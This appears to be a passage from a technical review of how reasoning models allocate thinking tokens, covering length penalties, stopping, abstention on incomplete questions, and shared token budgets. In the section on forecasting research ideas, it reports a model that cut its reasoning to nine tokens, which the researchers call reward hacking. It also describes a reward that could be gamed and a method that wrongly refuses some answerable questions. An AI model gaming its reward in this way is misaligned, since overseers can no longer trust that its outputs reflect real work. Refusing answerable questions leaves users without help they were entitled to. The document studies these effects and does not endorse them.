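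| Price per 1,000 tokens | Problem A | Problem B | Extra thinking goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, uniform | +0.030 | −0.010 | A only |
| 0.02, correct answers only | +0.030 | +0.009 | both |
| 0.08 × solve rate | −0.022 | +0.008 | B only |

If the true cost is 0.02 and both answers are equally valuable, the uniform price gives the right result. With a price of 0.08 times the solve rate, the model spends the tokens on B, where they add 0.01 correct answers, but not on A, where they would add 0.05. Thinking longer about B would be worthwhile only if a correct answer to it were worth more than twice as much, and even then the model should not neglect A.

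Using more tokens on hard problems therefore doesn't by itself show that a model allocates them well. Xiang and colleagues report that their model used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, compared with 2.41 times before training. But a model could raise this ratio by using more tokens on problems it has almost no chance of solving.

Pardinas and colleagues' results are more informative because they trained the same model on the same data with either a fixed penalty or a penalty scaled by the solve rate. The last column of the table gives the true cost of 1,000 tokens at which the two versions would have equal net reward. Below that cost, the version trained with the scaled penalty has higher net reward.

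| Test | Fixed penalty | Scaled penalty | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 71.7%, 11,100 tokens | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens | about 0.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.7%, 7,000 tokens | 70.8%, 7,400 tokens | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.6%, 1,500 tokens | 77.3%, 1,900 tokens | 0.04 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.9%, 4,500 tokens | 69.8%, 5,800 tokens | 0.007 |

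At a true cost of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the scaled penalty does better on three of the four tests and worse on GPQA. The AIME has only 30 problems, so its result is uncertain, but the gain there is too large for 200 extra tokens to explain. A penalty that misstates the cost of computation seems to have produced the better policy.

### The penalty as a training aid

Defenders of these designs can reply that the penalty is meant to steer training, not to measure computation cost. A uniform penalty per unit of computation discourages long attempts at problems the model can't yet solve, whereas one that rises with the solve rate stays low until the model improves. Once the model solves problem B 90% of the time, the penalty per unit is the same on B as on problem A.

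Pardinas and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the AIME problems that the fixed-penalty model solved least often, the scaled penalty made attempts longer and raised accuracy from 10% to 22%. Choosing the problems on which the fixed-penalty model did worst exaggerates the gain somewhat. On easier problems, the scaled penalty made correct answers shorter.

The reply defends the practice but weakens the argument that training produces optimal decisions about when to think. If the training reward is deliberately different from net reward, premise 1 no longer applies, and the best policy for that reward may not be the best at the true cost. The designer has to measure the finished model's accuracy and token use and weigh one against the other at the true cost. The price of computation also stays low permanently on problems the model never learns to solve.

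*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows how a penalty can help training and how it can do harm. Its models choose among listed options and reason only when their initial prediction is uncertain. The reward is how much reasoning improves the model's probabilities, minus 0.0001 for each token over a budget. Zhuang and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model on new examples of the training tasks and on DecisionPivot, a set of paired problems that differ in one decisive detail. The model has to get both problems in a pair right.

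| Training | Average tokens, training tasks | Accuracy, training tasks | Pairs correct, DecisionPivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,140 | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 tokens | 511 | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 tokens | 677 | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| Budget of 3,072 tokens | 722 | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 1,186 | 74.5% | 61.7% |

All three penalised versions had the same penalty per token beyond the budget, so the harm came from the token count at which the penalty began. Accuracy on the training tasks hardly changed, so a designer who tested only on those tasks would have seen no harm in the 512-token budget, which lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on problems that need more computation.

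The penalty helped mainly by making the models finish their reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the 9-billion-parameter model finished within the 4,096-token limit only 46% of the time, often failing because it was repeating itself. Afterwards, the figure was 94%. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues replaced the part of the reward that measures decision quality with random noise, and the penalty still made nearly all reasoning end within the limit. Almost any penalty discourages endless repetition, which has no value, but the exact size of the penalty matters for long reasoning that is useful.

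Peng and colleagues' method also treats the penalty as an aid. It compares the length of each correct attempt only with other correct attempts at the same problem, and it gives this comparison less weight when the solve rate is low. The starting model averaged 72.5% on four maths tests with 4,522 tokens. Their method reached 72.2% with 3,095 tokens, while a plain linear penalty on correct answers reached 68.3% with 2,981. Most of the linear penalty's loss in accuracy came from GSM8K, the easiest test, where answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224 and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%.

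One would expect that pattern if the effective price of computation is highest where the model usually succeeds. Two other factors may have contributed. All the training problems came from competitions, so the model was applying behavior learned on them to easier problems, and the linear penalty was trained with GRPO while the new method used a different update rule.

Even a correct price may not make a model stop thinking at the right time. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, studied a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that typically settled on an answer after about 1,650 tokens but wrote about 3,700. The extra reasoning overturned a correct answer on 21% of their development problems and corrected a wrong one on only 5%. Stopping at the best moment would have raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, so stopping sooner would have helped even at a price of zero.

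In Jayabahu and Adeleke's experiments, reinforcement learning with several kinds of length reward cut the model's thinking by at most 6%. A penalty set at the same rate for every problem did slightly better than elaborate separate budgets for each problem. It mostly shortened the longest attempts, and the median attempt became longer. Their explanation is that one score for a chain of 5,000 tokens gives too little information about where to stop. Other researchers have achieved larger cuts with length penalties, so 6% is not a general limit.

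Jayabahu and Adeleke then tried a method that uses neither reinforcement learning nor a price. They found a pattern in the network's internal activity that controls how soon it stops reasoning, and trained the network to produce that pattern once it had reasoned far enough to answer correctly. Training on 24 problems cut thinking by 20% to 24% on five other sets of problems, while accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +2.7 percentage points. They don't claim to beat a well-tuned length penalty, but their training marked the point in each chain where the model could stop, which even an accurate price per token does not do.

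## Training that never rewards stopping early

Even with a correct penalty on computation, a model learns nothing about a decision that training never tests. For a single problem, this can happen in three ways: training doesn't penalize thinking, every training problem has an answer, or the model never tries stopping early. Each distorts the estimated difference in value between continuing and stopping, and each needs a different remedy.

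### When thinking is free

When computation isn't penalized, the value of continuing minus the value of stopping is the expected improvement in the answer, which is never negative for an ideal agent. In the two-option example, the agent does better by waiting for a difference of 11 than for a difference of 10, although the gain is only 0.00008 and takes three more samples on average. No stopping rule is best, because a more patient one always gets slightly more reward.

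A language model often reaches a point where further reasoning no longer changes its answer. If training doesn't penalize computation, stopping there earns the same reward as continuing, so the length of the reasoning depends on what the model learned in earlier training and on side effects of the update rule. Such training discourages reasoning only when it makes answers worse.

The best-known example of growth in response length is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose responses went from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. DeepSeek trained it in early 2025, rewarding correct answers and correct format without penalising length. Its accuracy on competition maths rose steeply as its responses lengthened, so much of the extra reasoning was probably useful. GRPO's division by length may explain some of the remaining growth.

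Responses don't always grow longer under such training, however. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary GRPO to models that already reasoned at length. On the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses fell from 12,300 tokens to 8,767, while its accuracy rose from 25.1% to 28.3%. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses fell from 15,920 tokens to 10,573, with almost the same accuracy. These models may have been reasoning past the point where it helped, and any limit on length in training would also have favoured shorter attempts. Ordinary GRPO still didn't bring the smaller model to its best length, since a change in how the researchers sampled its training attempts, described below, cut its responses to 7,243 tokens with 28.8% accuracy.

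### When every problem has an answer

Suppose a model has read a question and there is a probability s that the question lacks the information needed to answer it. The model can abstain, for instance by pointing out what is missing, or it can reason further and give an answer. Let a correct answer or a justified abstention be worth 1 and anything else 0. If the model would be right on a share a of answerable questions, and the further reasoning costs k, then

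continuing − abstaining = (1 − s)a − k − s

With a = 0.8, k = 0.02 and s = 0.9, the difference is −0.84, so the model should abstain. But if every training problem has an answer, s is zero in training, even when the model writes that a number seems to be missing, and the difference is +0.78. The number is always either in the problem or derivable from the others, so training reinforces looking again.

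Penalizing tokens doesn't fix this. In training, abstaining would score higher than continuing only if the penalty for further reasoning exceeded 0.8. Even then, a quick guess would do at least as well as abstaining, because it saves the same tokens and is sometimes right.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested what models do with such questions. Their simplest set contains 50 formulas such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", with no information about a or b. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 4,757 tokens on average and abstained on 6% of them. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, wrote 338 tokens and abstained on 70%. The researchers also removed one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems:

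| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number removed | Abstained when number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

All four reasoning models wrote at least twice as much when the problem had no solution. Only o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o, so a model that reasons at length doesn't have to be poor at abstaining.

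Responses to incomplete questions could reasonably be somewhat longer, since establishing that information is missing can take longer than using it. But DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt about whether the question was solvable in 95.5% of its responses to the incomplete GSM8K problems, on average in the second of about 54 steps. This early doubt is weaker evidence that a question is incomplete if the model often doubts complete questions too. In that case, rereading the question is sensible, but fifty more steps are hard to justify.

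Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning with too little restraint on length causes the habit, and that other models then learn it by imitation. They showed that imitation can spread it by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas. The model then wrote much longer answers to GSM8K problems, especially incomplete ones, and abstained less. They did not change the reward to test whether reinforcement learning causes the habit.

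*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of unanswerable question, including those with false premises and those whose answer nobody knows. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the dog's weight isn't given. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science. Allowing more reasoning tokens raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally made abstention worse.

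Both of those reasoning models learned by imitating other models' reasoning, so the 24% doesn't isolate the effect of reward. In a separate test, Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to isolating it by comparing successive versions of Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention. That fits the formula, but the lack of unanswerable problems wasn't the only difference between this stage and the earlier ones.

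A model can fail to abstain because it doesn't detect that information is missing, or because it detects the gap and answers anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used another language model as a judge to separate these failures. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap in 45.3% of incomplete questions and abstained on 18.6%. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model identified it in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. So about a third of the first model's failures to abstain, and two fifths of the second's, came after it had identified the gap. In the remaining failures the model never explicitly identified the gap, so a better rule for when to stop would not have been enough.

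### When the model never tries stopping

Suppose a model has the right answer after 500 tokens but stops there only once in 10,000 attempts, and otherwise continues to 4,000 tokens. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, stopping at 500 would reduce the total penalty by 0.035. If training samples a group of eight attempts per problem, only about one group in 1,250 contains an early stop. The other groups provide no direct evidence about the value of stopping at 500 tokens, so even a correct penalty has almost no effect on that decision.

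A penalty on computation can still shorten reasoning gradually. If attempts vary between 3,600 and 4,400 tokens, training favours the shorter ones and the whole range moves down. This stops working if intermediate lengths do worse than both longer and shorter ones, for example because a model that stops partway through checking its work tends to abandon a right answer.

Reinforcement learning may itself make early stopping rare. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) cites studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often kept reasoning even when told to answer directly, whereas models that had learned to reason by imitation consistently followed the instruction.

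Huang and colleagues argue that models can already identify when to stop, but ordinary sampling hides this ability. They first measured where the correct answer appears in successful solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. For every model tested, more than half of the solutions continued after that point. In one example, the model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and wrote 452 more. But at that point the model has no confirmation that its answer is correct. If checking takes 400 tokens and raises the chance of being correct from 80% to 90%, it is worthwhile whenever the penalty is below 0.00025 per token, even in the 80% of cases where the first answer was already correct.

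In their second experiment, a program searches for shorter chains of reasoning. It keeps several partial chains, extends each with its most probable next tokens, and retains the chains with the highest average log-probability per token. It accepts a chain when the marker that ends reasoning appears among the candidate next tokens. On 100 problems from MATH-500, keeping four chains gave 92% accuracy with 2,609 tokens, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens for random sampling. When the program instead chose chains by the probability of the latest token alone, accuracy fell to 79% and length to 2,129 tokens. In chains with a high average probability, the end marker was consistently the top candidate when it appeared.

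So the model's probabilities help identify short, correct chains that sampling seldom produces. That is weaker than having an estimate of the value of continuing. The search uses extra computation to compare many continuations before it commits to one, and the 2,609 figure excludes the tokens in the discarded chains. The baseline may also have been weak, since the same model scored 91.6% on the full set of 500 problems in the main experiments.

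Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for a signal inside the network that could be used to stop reasoning about unanswerable questions. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of five models as the models reasoned about 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable maths problems. On new problems, most of the classifiers could tell the two kinds apart with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily as the models reasoned, so at least some of the reasoning was still adding information about whether an answer existed.

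Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models and asked for an immediate answer. On more than half of the problems where a model had run out of tokens without reaching a conclusion, it correctly abstained at one or more interruptions. Because the models had many chances to abstain and "I don't know" is easy to produce, the researchers also asked them to explain why the question was unanswerable, and most could. But the request revealed that the question had no answer, so the explanations are weaker evidence of what the model would have concluded alone.

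### Effort that adapts without a price

There is also evidence that models adjust their effort sensibly without being penalized for it. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models a table of trials showing the values of several variables and an outcome, all either 0 or 1. Exactly two variables determine the outcome through a given logical rule, such as AND, and the model has to find them. The researchers varied the number of variables from 3 to 16, as well as the number of trials, for a total of 3,000 problems. They tested DeepSeek-R1, a Qwen reasoning model, and an ordinary counterpart of each.

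A model can solve the task by testing pairs of variables one at a time, or by going through the trials and eliminating the pairs each one rules out. With few variables the models mostly tested pairs, and with more variables they shifted towards elimination. They shifted less, or not at all, when the rule was XOR (exactly one of the two variables is 1) or its opposite, for which a single trial usually rules out fewer pairs. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stayed close to perfect throughout. Response length rose roughly in proportion to the number of variables, while the number of possible pairs rose from 3 to 120, so the models didn't check every pair.

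Hu and colleagues show that models trained without a reward for saving computation still change method and write more as problems get larger. This doesn't establish their conclusion that resource rationality, meaning the best use of limited computation, emerges without such a reward, because they don't compare the models' output lengths with an optimal length. A model that always wrote twice as many tokens as it needed would adapt to difficulty just as well while wasting half its computation. A program that checks every pair against every trial also takes longer on larger problems, even though it never decides when to stop.

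The task also makes stopping unusually easy, because every problem has a unique solution, which is certain once a single pair remains. Optimal stopping is hard when the answer is still uncertain and more work may or may not help. The ordinary models changed strategy too, so this behavior may come from the worked examples in their training data and not from reinforcement learning. A more direct test would hold the problem fixed, vary the penalty per token or the reward for a correct answer, and check whether the amount of reasoning changes accordingly.

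### The model that reasoned in nine tokens

In one case, a model almost stopped reasoning even though training didn't penalize tokens. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model also gained or lost half a point depending on whether it included a marked reasoning section, and another half point depending on whether it labelled its answer.

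Near training step 24,000, the responses suddenly became much longer and the reward collapsed. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to satisfy the format and give the prediction, and stayed at that length while the reward returned to about its earlier level. Mule and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model earned the reward without fulfilling its purpose. When they added a penalty for responses under 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before predicting.

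The nine-token response can also be read as optimal. If this network earns the same reward on these problems with and without reasoning, the best policy under any penalty on computation is to skip reasoning. The training reward did not penalize computation, but responses were limited to 3,600 tokens. An attempt cut off before its prediction would lose 3 points, plus more for format, so the sudden growth in length probably created an incentive to be brief.

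Other results in the same paper partly support this reading. The table shows the percentage of pairs that a model judged correctly in both orders of presentation. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Training | Main test | Other fields | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, by imitation | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| DAPO only | 72.7 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Reasoning examples, then DAPO | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
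| Reasoning examples, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |

On the main test, which resembles the training problems, the model that never reasons did best. On the other two tests, the best model was trained with Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's two divisions. But that model's reasoning also tended to shrink during training, often to a superficial remark, such as saying that one idea was more recent. So its advantage isn't clear evidence that long reasoning helps.

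Interpreting the model's behavior as thrift accounts only for what the reward measured. Mule and colleagues also wanted explanations that a scientist could inspect, but the reward gave points for including a reasoning section without checking its content. The model failed by that standard, but the fault was in how the reward scored the result, not in the decision about when to stop. The recovery also doesn't rule out that some reasoning could have helped, because, as in the two-step trap, a network that hasn't yet learned to reason usefully about a problem gains nothing from trying.

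### Adding occasions to stop

The simplest remedy for a training set in which every problem has an answer is to add problems that don't. Gu and colleagues trained their two models on a mixture of complete and incomplete maths questions. Their plain version gives 1 point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, −1 for abstaining on a complete question and 0 otherwise, with no charge for tokens. They compared it with an instruction to check for missing information first, and with a method they call Judge-Then-Solve. That method requires the model to begin with a verdict on whether the question is answerable and to end its reasoning at once if the verdict is no. The results for the 14-billion-parameter model are:

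| Method | Abstained, incomplete questions | Tokens, incomplete questions | Correct, complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.6% | 2,606 | 91.8% |
| Instruction only | 52.7% | 715 | 89.1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 1,765 | 90.3% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 349 | 86.8% |

An instruction in the prompt made the model abstain as often as plain reinforcement learning did, with fewer than half the tokens. The model therefore already had much of the ability to stop and needed only a prompt to use it. The one-point penalty for wrongly abstaining may also have made the trained model abstain less. If the model answers 90% of complete questions correctly, abstaining earns more reward on average only when the chance that information is missing exceeds about 66%. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 47%.

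Judge-Then-Solve does much better on incomplete questions, but it refuses 7.6% of complete ones. One likely reason is that the model must decide whether to answer before it starts solving, when it has the least evidence. Whether the method helps overall depends on how often users leave something out. If correct answers and justified abstentions count equally and token use is ignored, Judge-Then-Solve beats the original model once about 7% of questions are incomplete, and beats plain reinforcement learning above about 9%. For the Qwen model, these thresholds are about 7% and 23%.

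Training on incomplete questions also shortened responses to problems that do have answers. On 450 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, the Qwen model's responses fell from about 44,000 tokens to 34,800 after plain reinforcement learning. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts hardly changed, at 86.4% before and 86.9% after. Learning to abstain can also carry over to new kinds of unanswerable question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning to abstain and explain what is missing also refused more reliably on two benchmarks not used in training.

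*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared three training rewards and showed that learning to abstain is different from learning to stop promptly. The researchers first found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify that information was missing. In a comparison study, 83 people took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The researchers then trained four models on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. The first reward scored only accuracy, counting a justified abstention as correct. The second also subtracted 0.0001 for each token beyond a minimum length. The third, called SURE, subtracted up to half a point depending on the share of the reasoning that came after the model first mentioned missing information.

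| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Accuracy minus length charge | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

All three rewards improved abstention. The paper gives the average gain as 14.7 points in one place and 17.5 in another. But models trained on accuracy alone still wrote almost as much as before on unanswerable questions. They learned to give up but not to do so early, as expected when training rewards giving up and doesn't penalize thinking. Gu and colleagues' plain reward did shorten responses without such a penalty, perhaps because their models' responses were much longer to begin with.

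SURE preserved accuracy better than the length penalty, but it doesn't penalize the amount of computation. It depends on the proportion of reasoning that comes after the first mention of the gap, so ten wasted sentences out of twenty lower the score as much as a thousand out of two thousand. A model could also raise its score by mentioning the gap later. The researchers checked for this and found that the models mostly shortened their reasoning instead.

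If the problem is that early stops never occur, the remedy is to add some to the training attempts. Huang and colleagues replaced two of the eight attempts at each problem with short reasoning chains found by a version of their search, and left the reward unchanged. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 93.0% with 2,141 tokens, compared with 92.0% and 3,219 tokens under ordinary GRPO. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2025 AIME, accuracy was 66.6% with both methods, but adding the short chains reduced length from 13,981 tokens to 10,052. In a test with the smallest model, it increased training time from 27.1 hours to 30.2.

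Only the sampled attempts differed, so ordinary sampling had been leaving out evidence that short reasoning works. But with a reward for correctness alone, all attempts get an advantage of zero when every attempt in the group succeeds, so training doesn't favor the short ones. The model therefore has to learn brevity from problems where some attempts fail and apply it to problems it always solves.

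Liu and colleagues didn't change the model's weights, but added a program that monitors the model's internal signal that a question is unanswerable and prompts it to abstain when the signal is strong enough. For the smallest Llama-based model, this raised abstention on unanswerable maths problems from 16.9% to 60.9% and cut tokens from 5,088 to 2,419, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by about one point. The designer has to supply the rule for acting on the signal, so the improvement doesn't come from a stopping policy the model learned from reward.

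## Dividing one budget among several problems

In the language-model training described so far, each attempt has its own limit, so tokens saved on one problem don't help with any other. Users often set one limit for several problems. For example, a programmer may give a coding agent ten bugs to fix and a single token budget, so any tokens the agent uses on the first bug are unavailable for the rest. A shared budget tests stopping decisions better than a single problem does. Nobody has to guess how much a token is worth, because the budget and the other problems determine it, and the total score shows how well the model divided its effort.

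### The price that other problems set

Suppose two problems share a budget of B tokens. The first is worth v₁ points, and the model solves it with probability p₁(t₁) after t₁ tokens. The second is worth v₂ points, with probability p₂(t₂) after t₂ tokens. Moving one token from the first problem to the second changes the expected score by

v₂p₂′(t₂) − v₁p₁′(t₁)

where p′ is the increase in the chance of success from one more token. If this is positive, the move helps, and if it is negative, the opposite move helps. When the best division gives tokens to both problems, neither move helps, so

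v₁p₁′(t₁) = v₂p₂′(t₂) = λ

Here λ is the reward a token would have added if used on the other problem, which economists call its shadow price. Maximising the net reward v·p(t) − λt for each problem separately, with λ as the computation cost per token, satisfies the same condition.

For example, suppose two problems each have a 1 − e^(−t/1000) chance of being solved with t tokens, but one is worth 1 point and the other 3. The marginal gains are equal when the three-point problem gets about 1,100 more tokens than the other.

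| Budget | Tokens for 1 point | Tokens for 3 points | Best score | Score with equal split | λ, in points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,451 | 2,549 | 3.53 | 3.46 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.90 | 1.57 | 1.10 |

With the smaller budget, the one-point problem gets no tokens, because even its first tokens would earn only 1 point per 1,000. When the budget is cut to a quarter, the return per token at which the model should stop thinking is almost five times as high, so a model that has learned to stop at one fixed return can't divide both budgets well.

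### When the first tokens earn nothing

The rule works best when each token helps less than the one before, but reasoning often doesn't behave that way. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter maths model almost never succeeds below a certain length, improves steeply beyond it and then levels off. Suppose two problems worth 1 point each need exactly 800 tokens, and the budget is 1,000. With 500 tokens each, one more token gains nothing on either problem, so the marginal gains are equal, but the model solves neither. Giving one problem 800 tokens would earn a point.

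Wan and colleagues therefore add a second condition: a problem should get tokens only if its total expected gain exceeds λ times the total tokens it would use. Even this doesn't always settle how to divide the budget. In the example, both problems should get tokens when λ is below 1/800 of a point per token, and neither should when λ is above it, so no value of λ selects just one.

Their program, CLEAR, applies these conditions from outside the model. A small separate network predicts how long each solution will be. CLEAR then searches for the per-token penalty at which total demand for tokens fits the budget, and sets a token limit for each problem. The table shows the share of 500 mixed maths problems that the unchanged 7-billion-parameter model solved with an average of 256 tokens per problem.

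| How the limits were set | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| In proportion to predicted length | 0.6% |
| Equal for all problems | 3.0% |
| Shortest predicted solutions first | 14.2% |
| CLEAR | 14.6% |
| Shortest true solutions first | 19.0% |

Most of the gain comes from giving up on long problems, since simply giving tokens to the shortest ones first does nearly as well as CLEAR. Limits proportional to length do worst because they take tokens from short problems and still leave too few for long ones. With an average of 2,048 tokens per problem, the choice of method matters little. Equal limits solve 21.6% of problems and CLEAR solves 22.8%.

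*Give Up to Get More* (2026) makes a similar point about repeated attempts, where one more attempt helps most at intermediate difficulty. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a fourth attempt raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)³. The increase is 0.105 when p is 0.25, but only 0.001 when p is 0.9 and 0.010 when p is 0.01. Giving harder problems more attempts is close to optimal when the model solves most of the problems, but recovers almost none of the possible gain when the model fails most of them. Token penalties that shrink as the solve rate falls carry the same risk.

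### Exams with visible points

CLEAR does not show whether a model can ration its own reasoning. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested this by giving seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, with one token budget per exam. The models saw all the questions and their point values at the start, and could answer in any order, skip questions and return to them. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were larger models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

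The table shows how the number of tokens a model spent on a question correlated with three properties of the question. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means no relationship. The researchers assigned points at random for the last row.

| Property of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
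| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Later questions tended to get fewer tokens, with an average correlation of −0.34 between position and tokens. Working through an exam in order is as good as any other approach to ordering if every question carries the same points and the model can't judge difficulty in advance. The last questions then get too few tokens when the budget runs out.

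Ignoring how many points each question is worth is harder to justify, because the model can read the point values. In exams of 20 questions, the open models did substantial work on about eight. If all questions took the same number of tokens and were worth a random number of points from 1 to 15, the eight most valuable would be worth about 50% more than the first eight.

The weaker link between difficulty and token use in longer exams has more than one possible explanation. Fan and colleagues interpret it as a sign that models keep going once they have started a hard question, rather than planning for its difficulty. But good rationing could also weaken the link, because a model short of tokens should give up on hard questions.

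Their other results support their interpretation. They used separate attempts of up to 40,960 tokens to estimate how many points per token each model could earn on each question. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions a model worked on overlapped 59% with those offering the most points per token, exactly the overlap expected by chance, and 76% with the earliest questions. About a third of all tokens went to questions that the model had failed in the separate attempt.

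Changing the order of the questions was a more direct test. In some exams the easier questions carried more points, so a model that chose its own order should have scored about the same whatever order they appeared in. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when the hard questions came first than when the easy ones came first.

Fan and colleagues also put each question in its own prompt with an equal share of the budget. With 5 questions, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. With 20 questions, all seven models scored lower when they did so, by 5.0 points on average. Part of that loss may come from having 20 questions in one prompt rather than from how the models divided the tokens.

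### Planning before solving

Telling the models to plan their allocation made them spread their tokens more widely. In exams of 20 questions, the open models did substantial work on 54% of the questions instead of 40%. But they didn't direct more tokens to the questions worth more points, and the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

One possible reason is that the models can't predict how many tokens a problem will take. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) asked 20 models to plan before solving anything. They tested ten of the models both with and without extended reasoning. Each plan listed which of about 30 problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to use on each. The total budget was half the number of tokens the model had used when it attempted the same problems separately.

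The researchers replayed each plan against those recorded attempts and scored it on a scale where a random order gets 0 and the best selection in hindsight gets 1. The average score was 0.10 when they used only the plan's choice and order of problems, and −0.60 when they also enforced its token amounts. Replacing those amounts with equal shares closed 57% of the gap. In a separate test with only problems the model had already solved, the score with token amounts enforced was still negative in 66 of 71 sets.

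The enforced score is harsh because a problem earns nothing if its allocation is even one token shorter than the recorded attempt, although a model's solutions vary in length between attempts. This requirement doesn't apply to the random orders that define zero, so a score of −0.60 doesn't mean that the plans were worse than random plans under the same rules. The score of 0.10 is more informative because it shows that even the models' choice and order of problems were only slightly better than random.

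### What a better division would be worth

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how models divided a budget among several problems with the best division in hindsight. Each contest contained three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, all from mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model used on average when it had no limit. To find the best division, the researchers ran each problem alone, five times at each of five budget levels, and calculated which division of the contest budget would have produced the most correct answers.

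When the six main models worked without tools, the best division of the budget averaged 1.16 more correct answers per contest than they achieved. Splitting the budget equally also beat four of the six at the looser budget, according to the paper's results section, though the abstract gives the number as three.

In both comparisons, the best division is chosen using the results of the separate runs. No real policy has this information, because it has to spend tokens to learn whether a problem is going well. The best division also benefits from luck. Suppose a problem's true success rate is 50% at each of three budget levels. With five runs at each level, the highest observed rate averages 68%, and the calculation uses that rate for the problem. Some features of the method understate the best division's performance, such as counting each attempt's full token limit even if it used fewer, so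 the size of the overstatement is uncertain.

The figure for equal splitting is even more inflated, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 25 separate runs succeeded using no more than a sixth of the contest budget. If each run had a 10% chance of doing this, the problem would count as solved 93% of the time, while a model that really split its budget equally would solve it 10% of the time. Scoring below this figure is therefore weak evidence that a model divides its budget badly.

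Wang and colleagues also tested a rule that an agent can follow in practice. In this version of the contests, the models used tools, and the budget limited how many actions they could take. The rule made the agent try every problem once before taking a second action on any. At the tighter budget, it raised the programming scores of all three models tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, went from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10. These models could therefore have done much better with the same budget, at least in programming. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the rule sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The researchers think this is because a model learns more about whether further work is likely to help from compiling and testing code than from a first look at a maths problem.

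The six main models include OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. The table shows how far these two fell short of the best division at the looser budget.

| Model and setting | Mathematics | Programming | Abstract reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
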